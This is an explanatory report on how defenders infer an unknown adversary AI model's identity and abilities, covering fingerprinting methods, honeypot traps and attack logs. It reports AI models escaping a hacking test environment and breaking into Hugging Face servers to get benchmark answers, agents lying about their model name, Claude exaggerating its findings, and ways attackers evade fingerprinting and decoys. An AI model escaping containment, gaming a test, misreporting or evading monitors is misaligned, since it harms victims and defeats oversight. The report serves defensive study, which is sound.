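# Inferring the Capabilities of an Unknown Adversary AI Model from Black-Box Observation

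## What a defender wants to know about an opposing AI system, and what it can see

Inferring the capabilities of an unknown AI model means estimating from the outside what it can do and where it fails. The people who need these estimates usually did not build the model and cannot look inside it. They may work for a government office that tests foreign models, a security team whose network is under attack, or a company assessing a competitor. In this report, the defender is whoever makes the estimate, and the target model is the model being assessed.

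In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, discovered an intruder on its servers. The intruder was an AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop with software tools without a person choosing each step. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines. It then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company used its own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, and reconstructed a timeline of the attack within hours instead of the usual days.

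Hugging Face could tell a good deal from the log about what the agent had done, but little about what it was. The harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a control loop, appeared to be made for security research. The company could not identify the model itself, but thought it might be a jailbroken commercial model, meaning one that someone has manipulated into ignoring its safety rules, or an unrestricted open-weight model, whose files anyone can download.

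Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. Several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had been taking an internal test of hacking ability with their refusals reduced. They broke out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so a defender comparing the log with the behaviour of public models could at best have found a related model.

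### Four questions

Hugging Face first asked which system it faced. Identifying the system is valuable mostly because, if it is a public model, other people have already tested it.

A defender also wants to know how large or costly the system is, which helps in estimating who could have built it and how long an attacker can afford to run thousands of copies.

A defender also wants to know what the system can do at its best, which may be well beyond anything it has done so far. The defender needs this estimate to decide how much protection is enough.

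Finally, the defender wants to know where the system fails. One kind of failure is agent hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions that somebody has hidden in a web page or email. The US agency NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. This kind of weakness matters to a defender who is fighting the system and to one whose suppliers have quietly adopted it.

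Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. Hugging Face would have learned very little from the name of OpenAI's prototype, because the prototype had no public test results. A model skilled enough to write working exploits may still have weaknesses, such as obeying a stray instruction in a document it reads.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

What a defender can learn depends on how much of the model's working it can see, so the working needs a short explanation. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

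$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. If there are only three candidate tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An ordinary user sees the chosen token but not the probabilities.

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that determine the logits. Large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training adjusts the parameters step by step until the model gives high probability to the sort of text its developers want, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would then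 need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active fraction counts.)

The parameter count mostly determines what the model costs to run, and training compute mostly determines what it cost to make. The distinction matters to a defender, though people tend to call both "size". Neither alone determines how capable the model is, because data quality and training methods also matter.

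### Levels of access

The least evidence a defender can have is the traces an attack leaves, such as commands, files and messages. The defender did not choose the inputs and can't run the experiment again. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), a set of US Army slides, uses the term "hidden box" for cases where an outsider has no direct access and only assumptions about a model's training or behaviour. Traces set a minimum for the estimate of the agent's ability, because the agent did at least what the log shows. They may also hint at the harness or the model family, but they carry almost no information about the model's size.

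At the next level of access, the defender can choose queries and see the model's answers, usually through an API, the interface that lets other people's programs use a company's model. This is what most researchers mean by black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most third-party evaluations. The defender can compare the answers with those of known models, give the model tests, and try out attacks.

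A defender who signs up like any other customer gets the product with its filters on. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that these guardrails can hide the full extent of a model's abilities, and that rate limits may leave an evaluator with too few answers for a statistically significant result. A developer that wants a good evaluation can supply a version that doesn't refuse, or show the model's intermediate reasoning, which helps to distinguish refusal from inability. A defender studying a rival's model can't count on being given either.

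Some services also return token probabilities, which can greatly reduce the number of queries a defender needs. If the model gives a one-token answer a probability of one in a thousand, a defender who sees only answers needs about 700 queries for an even chance of seeing it at least once, while one who also sees probabilities needs a single query, provided the service lists tokens that unlikely. Charnock and colleagues note that probabilities make test results less noisy, and that earlier researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

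Researchers often call this level "grey-box", but the term has more than one meaning. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses it for access to probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator is typically a business that runs somebody else's model and holds the logs, prompts and records of tool use. Such a business may know exactly what an agent did but have no access to probabilities.

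The highest level of access is white-box access, which a defender gets by downloading the model's weights. The defender can then inspect the model's internal activity as well as its answers, count its parameters, run as many tests as the available hardware allows, and train the model further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. But the weights don't come with a record of the training compute, and reading abilities directly from them is hard because, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* cautions, these networks are highly complicated.

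| What the defender has | Which system is it? | How large or costly? | What can it do at its best? | Where does it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of attacks | Hints | Very little | A floor | Only failures that happen to show |
| Answers to chosen queries | Comparison with known models | Rough, indirect estimates | Tests, with filters in the way | Trial attacks |
| Token probabilities as well | Finer comparison | Some details of size and design | The same tests with less noise | Unlikely answers become visible |
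| Downloaded weights | Direct comparison of files | Exact parameter count, estimated training compute | Tests plus further training | Trial attacks plus inspection |

A defender without the weights can sometimes learn part of what they would reveal by studying a surrogate, a model it can inspect in place of the target. In a face recognition example from Bastian, attack images designed on one network also substantially impaired the performance of a second network with a different structure and separate training data. The defender has to check whether this works for a given pair of models.

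### What a system can do and what it usually does

Capability is what a system can do when it is well set up and trying. It can differ a lot from usual behaviour, as the July incident clearly shows. OpenAI normally runs classifiers that stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking, but it left them off during the test to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities". A customer who asked the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol to break into a company would have seen behaviour limited by the classifiers, while Hugging Face encountered the capability itself.

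A model's performance depends partly on its agent harness. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes results from the benchmark's paper, which lists scores for pairings of a model with a harness. The best pairing solved 157 tasks, while most solved fewer than 15. An attack log likewise shows a defender what a model did in a particular harness, and the same model could do more next month in a better one.

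### Why success and failure count differently

In October 2026 the security firm Irregular reported on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This result shows that the model can complete those three scenarios, at least under the test conditions, but not how reliably, since "at least once" might mean one run in many.

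The other ten are harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, run out of time, or needed a tool that the harness didn't provide. It may even have been sandbagging, which means scoring below its real ability. It may also have been unlucky, since a system that succeeds on one attempt in twenty will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Evaluators call a dangerous ability that goes undetected a false negative, and Charnock and colleagues count fewer false negatives among the main benefits of deeper access.

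So a defender can infer an ability from a real success but cannot rule one out from a failure. OpenAI's models tried to get the solutions to ExploitGym's tasks. If they had succeeded and submitted those solutions unnoticed, they would have received credit for exploits they had copied. They would still have shown an alarming ability, but not the one the benchmark was meant to measure. Before drawing a conclusion from a success, a defender has to find out how the system achieved it and whether a person helped.

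### Who does this work

Incident responders such as Hugging Face's and private testing firms such as Irregular do some of the work of assessing adversary AI systems. In the United States, it is also an official task of CAISI, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formed in June 2025 by restructuring the AI Safety Institute that the Biden administration had set up in 2023. The House Science Committee (2026) lists evaluations of "U.S. and adversary AI systems" among the duties Lutnick assigned to CAISI.

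A month later the White House repeated the instruction in its *2025 AI Action Plan*. CAISI was to assess what adversaries' AI systems in the American economy can do, and to work with national security agencies on the weaknesses, backdoors and foreign influence that might come with them. Breaking Defense noted that the plan also gave the Defense Department a role in assessing adversaries' progress.

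The centre has since changed its name again, but its current mandate still includes assessing adversary systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) describes the wider federal switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which the new name follows. Control of the centre may also be shifting. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information.

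"Adversary" is a relative term in these documents, since each party may apply the word, or the idea, to the other. Bastian's slides cover the reverse case, in which adversaries probe American military AI with much the same levels of access. When a Chinese magazine translated an American think tank's report on the dangers of Chinese AI, its editors called the report a product of "confrontational" thinking and urged readers to be critical (Huxiu, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”*, 2026). The Hugging Face case doesn't fit national lines. The attacking models were American, and when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai that CAISI has also assessed. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) took this as evidence that closed models are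 not inherently safer.

### Rivals with open weights

CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 closely because Z.ai had published the weights. The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026, were also public. Many of the Chinese models that worry American officials have open weights, so a defender gets the highest level of access without the developer's cooperation.

Openness also helps attackers. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A defender should therefore judge an open model by what it can do without its safeguards. The report also cites press accounts of break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A defender who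 knows this can study the tool and at least a close relative of the model on its own machines, which Hugging Face could not do in July.

This advantage may not last. The committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, defenders would have to rely on queries, or on traces alone, as they already must with secret systems.

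## Identifying the model behind an attack or a service

A defender who identifies the target model can look up its published test scores, price and reported weaknesses. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) point out in *LLMmap* that anyone who identifies an open-weight model behind an application can also download a copy and study it directly.

Researchers identify an unknown system by comparing its behaviour with that of known ones and looking for the closest match, a method they call fingerprinting. Security testers have long used it to identify a computer's operating system from how it responds to malformed network packets. Language models are harder to recognise because their output is partly random and varies with their operators' instructions. The methods depend on whether the defender can query the model or only observe its behaviour.

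### Asking questions

Models often answer incorrectly when asked which model they are. Among those that Pasquini and colleagues tested, only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version correctly. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a Chinese model, named DeepMind as its maker, and SOLAR-10.7B identified itself as GPT-3. Such errors usually come from training on other models' output. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

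Wrong answers can still identify a model if it gives them consistently. For example, Phi-3-mini identifies itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identifies itself as Phi. LLMmap, a tool built by Pasquini and colleagues, therefore uses answers as evidence whether or not they are true. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different instructions. The team collected about 50 candidates, including questions about the model's training, harmful requests that models refuse in characteristic words, and sentences that mix languages. They then ran a search to pick the eight that worked best together.

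The team simulated applications built on 42 model versions, pairing each version with 75 combinations of system prompt, randomness setting and surrounding software. They then trained a small neural network to identify the version from an application's answers to the eight questions. On applications with new system prompts and settings, it identified the right version 95.3% of the time. With only three questions, its accuracy was about 90%.

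An operator can try to hide the model by replacing any answer that contains a refusal or a model's name. This filtering cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but switching to other kinds of questions recovered most of the loss. A defender can identify a model even from ordinary requests, such as rewriting a sentence, by sending enough of them.

The same approach works on a coding agent, where the defender runs the harness and a remote service supplies the model. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave such agents six small programming tasks. The tasks show whether a model checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when the specification contradicts the tests. Across 24 models, their classifier identified the right one in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness.

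### Checking a service against the original

Sometimes the defender already has a name for the model and wants to check whether it is correct. For example, a company that sells access to Meta's Llama 3 may be running a compressed or altered version, to which Meta's published scores don't quite apply. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a statistical question of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

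The defender sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each. It then counts, for pairs of answers to the same prompt, the positions at which both have the same token. If $k$ is that count, $p$ and $p'$ are answers from the trusted copy, and $q$ and $q'$ are answers from the service, the distance between the two is, up to scaling,

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

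Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 20 positions on average, but an answer from the copy and one from the service agree at only 14. Then $D = 20 + 20 - 28 = 12$. If the models were identical, $D$ would be close to zero. The defender tests whether 12 could be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and checking how often $D$ is at least 12.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried, including quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money). They then tested 31 commercial services running Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But a difference in wording doesn't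 necessarily mean a difference in ability. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their scores were.

Other researchers got worse results from the same test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reported that the test detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, which is its false alarm rate. Copies of the same model could also look quite different on different serving software. So a positive result shows that something differs, though the cause may be harmless, and a negative result is weak evidence that the service is running the original model.

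The test also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. For a closed model, the defender can instead use samples it collected from the service earlier, which will show whether the service has changed but not which model it runs.

### Shared mistakes

If a model matches no known model exactly, the defender may still be able to identify related models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) does this with obscure factual questions, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. It takes the questions that two models both answer incorrectly and measures how often they give the same wrong answer. Unrelated models rarely do, so frequent matches suggest that the models are related. Li wrote the questions mainly to estimate how many parameters a model has.

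The median share of matching wrong answers is zero for pairs of models from different companies, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-pro have a share of 56%. Li reads a share of 30% or more, together with a large overlap in correct answers, as a sign that two models have the same underlying weights. A share between 10% and 30% suggests that one model descends from the other or that both have a common ancestor, and a lower share suggests separate training. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of nine questions, and Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update of 4 supports Li's reading of that pair.

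Nine questions is a small sample, and many of Li's comparisons are not much larger. When two models got only ten of the same questions wrong, a single coincidence reaches the 10% line. Li also compared about 14,000 pairs across companies, so some high scores will be due to chance. Others may come from shared training data. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 repeats the mistakes of models from four developers, which Li takes as a sign that Baidu trained it on a mixture of other models' outputs.

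A defender who finds a match can start from that model family's test results. The lack of a match is less informative, because a company may retrain from scratch between versions. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 share fewer than 10% of their mistakes, so they look unrelated by this test even though they are successive OpenAI models.

### Traps for an attacking agent

An attacker won't sit still for eight questions. The defender sees only the requests and commands that reach its own machines, and has no way to query the model that produced them. It does, however, decide what is on those machines. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, use this to make attacking agents give themselves away. (The title comes from a Bible story in which people reveal their origin by how they pronounce a word.)

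The traps are honeypots, decoy systems built to attract intruders. One poses as a server holding passwords and keys for a set of electrical substations. It uses MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. The agent must state which model it is running on before the server opens a session. Before it gets the keys, it must also write an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change, as a careful company might require of an employee.

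The paper gives a measure of how well one such interaction, or "gate", separates the candidates:

$$\delta(g) = \mathbb{E}_{c \neq c'}\big[\mathrm{TV}(g(A_c), g(A_{c'}))\big], \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here $g(A_c)$ is the distribution of what an agent with configuration $c$ (a particular model in a particular harness) enters at the gate $g$. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if two agents behave identically and 1 if their entries never overlap. Suppose one model logs in as "admin" 90% of the time and "root" 10%, while another splits 60–40. The distance is 0.3, and a defender who guesses between them from one login will be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Models can differ much more in a paragraph of free text.

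Nobody can calculate $\delta$ exactly for free text, so the researchers improved their traps by trial and error. An AI agent designed a decoy, and several models attacked it. Another agent then tried to sort the recordings by model without seeing the labels. The attacking agents also answered questions about whether they had suspected a trap, and a third agent used the results to revise the design.

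### What the agents gave away

Asking for a name inside the protocol works surprisingly well. On the three traps that asked, the agent gave its true name at some point in 89% of runs. However, 32% of runs included at least one false name, and 7% included only false names. Most of the false names were placeholders or the names of retired models. On the substation server, 13 of the 15 models claimed at least once to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One agent running on Grok 4.6 tried to open a session 123 times under 69 different labels and gave its real name once.

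The researchers ignored names on a list of common fakes and took the first plausible name that remained. This identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they took the first name of any sort.

Hiding an instruction to the agent in the server's text was more direct but worked much less well. In a comparison with five models, the protocol field revealed the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs, while the hidden instruction revealed it in none of 30. The agents recognised the instruction as an attack, and some warned their operators that the machine was a trap.

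When an agent gives no usable name, the system falls back on its writing. It breaks the text into sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to the rarer ones, producing a long list of numbers, $f$. The average list for each known model $m$ is that model's template, $T_m$. After subtracting the overall average $\mu$, the classifier chooses the template that points in the most similar direction:

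$$\hat{m} = \arg\max_m \cos(f - \mu,\; T_m - \mu)$$

Adding a model requires only a few recorded attacks and no retraining. The method is crude, but more complicated methods did no better on known models and did worse on new models.

Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models in several harnesses on seven kinds of attack task. These are the shares of runs in which the system's first choice was right:

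| Trap | Declared name only | Writing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Change-approval desk | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| Remote login machine | 84% | Not used | Not used |

Random guessing would score about 7%, so the writing helps identify the model. But the headline accuracy of 90% depends mostly on agents saying who they are. On the two traps that use both the writing and these statements, combined accuracy stays at 90% to 92% when the classifier has never seen the attacker's harness or type of task. Accuracy from the writing alone falls from 45% to 36% on the substation server when the task is new.

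An attacker can tell its agent to give a false model name. When the researchers tried this with six models on the change-approval desk, the agents gave the assigned name in 92% of runs. The accuracy of identification by name fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method also became less accurate, because it accepts any plausible name. The writing-based method's accuracy fell only from 81% to 77%. If the defender accepts a name only when it has a template for that model, and otherwise identifies the model by its writing, overall accuracy recovers to 79%.

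A defender should expect worse results against a determined attacker. The test covered a single task, and the classifier had already seen that task, all six models and their harnesses. The assigned false names all belonged to models without templates, but an agent that claimed to be another model on the list would get past the repair. The agents had instructions to hide their names but none to change how they wrote.

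### Recognising the harness

A model's performance depends on its harness, so a defender will also want to identify the harness. Writing style is little help, because the harness affects it much less than the model does. Pasquini and colleagues instead built a trap to identify the harness by how it handles routine technical work.

The trap shows the agent three passwords or tokens in different formats. Some harnesses mask certain formats before the model reads them, so a token that comes back shortened helps identify the harness. The trap also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and checks whether several requests arrive at once or one after another. The researchers worked out the rules beforehand from the source code of about twenty harnesses.

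The rules identified the harness correctly in 92% of runs across four harnesses. The evidence was decisive in 44% of runs, and the answer was right in all of them. In most of the others, the rules relied on behaviour that the model itself could have caused, for example by setting its own time limit. Claude Code, the easiest harness to recognise, ran with only one model, so the experiment can't fully separate the harness's effects from the model's.

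### Watching a browser

Traps work only if the attacker wants something from them. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a website can recognise a browsing agent from its behaviour alone. In the study, 14 models answered questions on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon while a script recorded their clicks, scrolling, key presses and the pauses between these actions.

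A classifier trained on these records achieved average F1 scores of 73% to 79%, depending on the task. F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it names a model with the share of that model's sessions it finds. The score for the most recognisable model was 96%. Pauses were the strongest clue, and adding random delays made the classifier less accurate only until the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions. The average score rose from 27% after ten recorded events to 72% after a hundred.

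A model's browsing habits change with the harness and website much more than its writing style does. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, it did about as well as random guessing. Training on Wikipedia and testing on Amazon, or the reverse, cut the score to below 30%. A site owner can fix this by collecting examples from every harness and task they expect to see, but a defender can't collect examples from a harness that an attacker wrote in private.

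The harness may be easier to spot. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used browsing behaviour and technical details of each connection to distinguish six agent products from one another, from people and from ordinary web crawlers, with no errors on their test set. Three of the products ran the same model, so the differences between them must come from the surrounding software.

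None of these habits reveals ability directly. Lugoloobi and colleagues found no significant correlation between how recognisable a model was and how many questions it answered correctly. UI-TARS-1.5-7B was among the easiest to recognise but answered fewer than 3% of questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and was harder to recognise. A fingerprint therefore helps a defender estimate capability only by identifying a model whose test results are known.

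### Models that are not on the list

Most of the accuracy figures above come from closed-list identification, in which the right answer is always one of the candidates. A closed-list classifier picks one of the candidates even when the true model is not among them, so it would have misidentified OpenAI's unreleased prototype as a public model. Open-list identification, which also allows the answer "none of these", is harder.

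| Method | Candidates | Result when the target is listed | Recognising an unlisted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight questions (LLMmap) | 42 | 95% accuracy | About 82% accuracy |
| Coding tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 24 | 91–99% accuracy | About 80% balanced accuracy |
| Browser behaviour (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | 14 | 73–79% average F1 | Mostly somewhat better than chance |
| Traps (Pasquini and colleagues) | 15 | 90–92% accuracy, using names and writing | Only if the agent gives its name |

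Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on listed and unlisted models, so 80% means that roughly one verdict in five is wrong. A model that is easy to recognise when listed may still be hard to detect when unlisted. Seed-2.0-Lite had the highest F1 score in the browser study, but when the researchers left it off the list, their detector flagged it less accurately than chance on three of the four tasks. How much this should worry a defender depends on how likely an unlisted model was before the detector gave its verdict.

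Identification also gets harder as the list of candidate models grows. In the browser study, the score on Wikipedia questions fell from 97% with two candidates to 78% with fourteen, and a real defender faces hundreds of possible models.

Fine-tuned models, which somebody has trained further after release, fall between listed and unlisted models. LLMmap's weakest result was for Llama-3-70B, which it tended to confuse with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of the same model. This mistake may still help a defender, since the parent model's test results are a reasonable place to start. But attackers are likely to prefer versions without safeguards, and refusals are among the most informative answers for LLMmap, so removing the safeguards could disguise a model as well as make it more dangerous. An attacker could also imitate a different model. Wang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, which tunes a weaker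 model to reproduce another model's fingerprint.

An attack may also involve more than one model, as OpenAI's did in July. The trap classifier averages all the text from a run, so text from two models would blend into a fingerprint that may match neither. Several names in a run aren't reliable evidence of several models, since 31% of the single-model runs in *Say Shibboleth* produced two or more. Classifying each session's text separately would be safer, provided that each session involves only one model and has enough text to judge.

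### Laboratory attackers and real ones

In these trap experiments, the researchers launched the attacking agents themselves, wrote their tasks and targeted a single machine. Safety refusals kept many of the strongest commercial models out of the experiments, and Claude Opus 5 took part only through a special programme for security work. An attacker who builds a private harness, edits the agent's text or tells it to avoid paperwork could leave much less to analyse.

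Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI attacker identified publicly available honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions described the clues to look for, and 19% of the time when they didn't. They expect any published trap to become less effective and plan to keep generating new ones. A defender who didn't install traps before the attack has only the ordinary logs, unless the attacker makes a mistake. In one campaign, investigators found the names of the model and harness in files the attacker had left exposed.

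A small deployment of the trap on the open internet has recorded real attack attempts. In one, the trap identified DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which had been in the experiments. In the laboratory, the researchers could check every identification against the model they had launched, but the true model behind an attack from the internet is usually unknown.

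## Judging ability from attacks already seen

When a defender can't identify the model behind an attack, or has no test results for it, the attack is the main evidence of what the model can do. How much an observer can learn from it depends on their access. A victim sees only what reaches its own machines, while the model's provider sees the requests its customers send. In rare cases, an investigator can read the attacker's own files.

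### An attacker's exposed files

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, was lucky enough to see the attacker's own files in a campaign it reported in July 2026. A Chinese-speaking hacker was running DeepSeek's model in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, and sending it orders over Telegram. While carrying out one order, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory, which exposed session logs, target lists and attack scripts to the internet. Unit 42 could identify the model and the harness from the configuration files, so it didn't need fingerprinting.

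In a log from 7 May, the agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded public attack code, found 84 installations and identified one running a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent judged Langflow a poor prospect, compared ten families of software by how widely people used them, and switched to n8n, a workflow tool with about 25,000 exposed installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed a form that anyone could use without logging in, and the agent found none.

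The autonomous DeepSeek agent did not break into any systems. The hacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across both kinds of attack, but IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026), a summary for security managers, described all of them as targets of the autonomous agent. A defender who read only the summary could wrongly credit DeepSeek with the hacker's successes.

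The log sets a lower bound on the model's ability in this harness. The agent could find targets, work out from a security notice which versions had the flaw, recognise a dead end and choose a better line of attack. Unit 42 also argues that the agent failed only narrowly, because the settings on its targets happened to stop it. One session can't settle that. Suppose one Chinese n8n installation in 200 was open to the attack. A random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 60% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), although the full 25,000 would include about 125 vulnerable installations. The same agent would then have found victims if it had tried more installations, without being any more skilled.

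### A provider's view of its customers

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September 2025 and believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. It confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic could see what the operators asked and what Claude did in response, but not what they did with other models or by hand.

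Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based the figure on patterns of activity and on the volume and pace of requests, which reached several operations per second. It noted that far more data went into Claude than text came out, and concluded that Claude was analysing stolen files itself, not writing explanations for a person. The pace rules out a person typing each request. But an ordinary script can send several requests per second, so pace alone doesn't show that the model was making the decisions.

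The percentage also depends on what counts as work. In Anthropic's example of one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The human share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. Yet people chose the targets, built the framework that divided up the tasks, and decided when to move from scouting to attack, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Their approvals would have hidden any poor judgement by Claude at those points.

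Some security researchers doubted the claim. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica in November 2025 that he refused to believe attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. According to Anthropic's report, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and their framework split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. This partly answers Tentler, because it explains why Claude cooperated, but it doesn't explain how well Claude performed. Anthropic partly agrees with the sceptics about performance. It says Claude often exaggerated its findings, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. The company calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

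The public report doesn't include the logs, so outsiders can't check the 80–90% figure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models carried out a serious intrusion against Hugging Face without a person directing them, so the broader doubt about whether AI agents can do this now looks mistaken. But that incident doesn't tell us how much of the 2025 campaign Claude ran.

### Counting AI agents in decoys

Decoy servers can attract attackers who have no reason to report on themselves. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put vulnerable-looking servers on the internet to count how many visitors were AI agents. They hid instructions in the servers' text, assuming ordinary attack software would ignore them. A person might follow the instructions too, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own GPT-4o test agents took 1.2 seconds on average, while people need several seconds to read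 and type.

Over about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents. One of the eight followed the hidden instructions but took almost six seconds on average between commands, so Reworr and Volkov suspected a human. The project's website, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later listed 16.6 million interactions, with 14 possible agents and three that had also passed the timing test.

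A single attacker can make thousands of attempts, so these numbers don't mean that one attacker in five million is an AI. They also exclude any agent that ignores the hidden instructions, and the newer agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested did ignore them. If only one agent in ten follows them, 14 detections would represent about 140 agents.

The agents caught by decoy servers are also likely to be the ones that are worse at recognising decoys. An agent that recognises a decoy, like the one in *Rouxii* (2026), can leave before it reveals much. A defender who judged AI attackers by those caught this way would probably underestimate them. Reworr and Volkov add that attackers may keep some methods for well-protected targets and never use them on open servers of this kind.

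### What attackers ask AI to do

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google. Most of its examples are requests for help with tasks such as researching a known flaw, making a scam email more persuasive or adding encryption to malicious software, and few resemble an AI carrying out an attack.

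The researchers, from Google DeepMind, wanted to know at which stages AI would save attackers the most money. The catalogue helped them choose seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware, but it didn't give the costs, so they used records of past breaches and a survey of ten of Google's offensive security experts. The experts estimated what it would take a colleague of median skill, without AI, to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry.

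The most expensive stage was weaponization (preparing the malicious software or other means of attack), which accounted for about 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) came second at 19%, while installing the software on the victim's machines accounted for only 3%. An AI that halved the cost of weaponization would make the average attack about 18% cheaper, whereas one that made installation free would save only 3%.

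With 13 cases, a single attack can change the averages greatly. Including the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 raises the average cost of the final stage, in which attackers carry out their objective, from $16,500 to $525,000.

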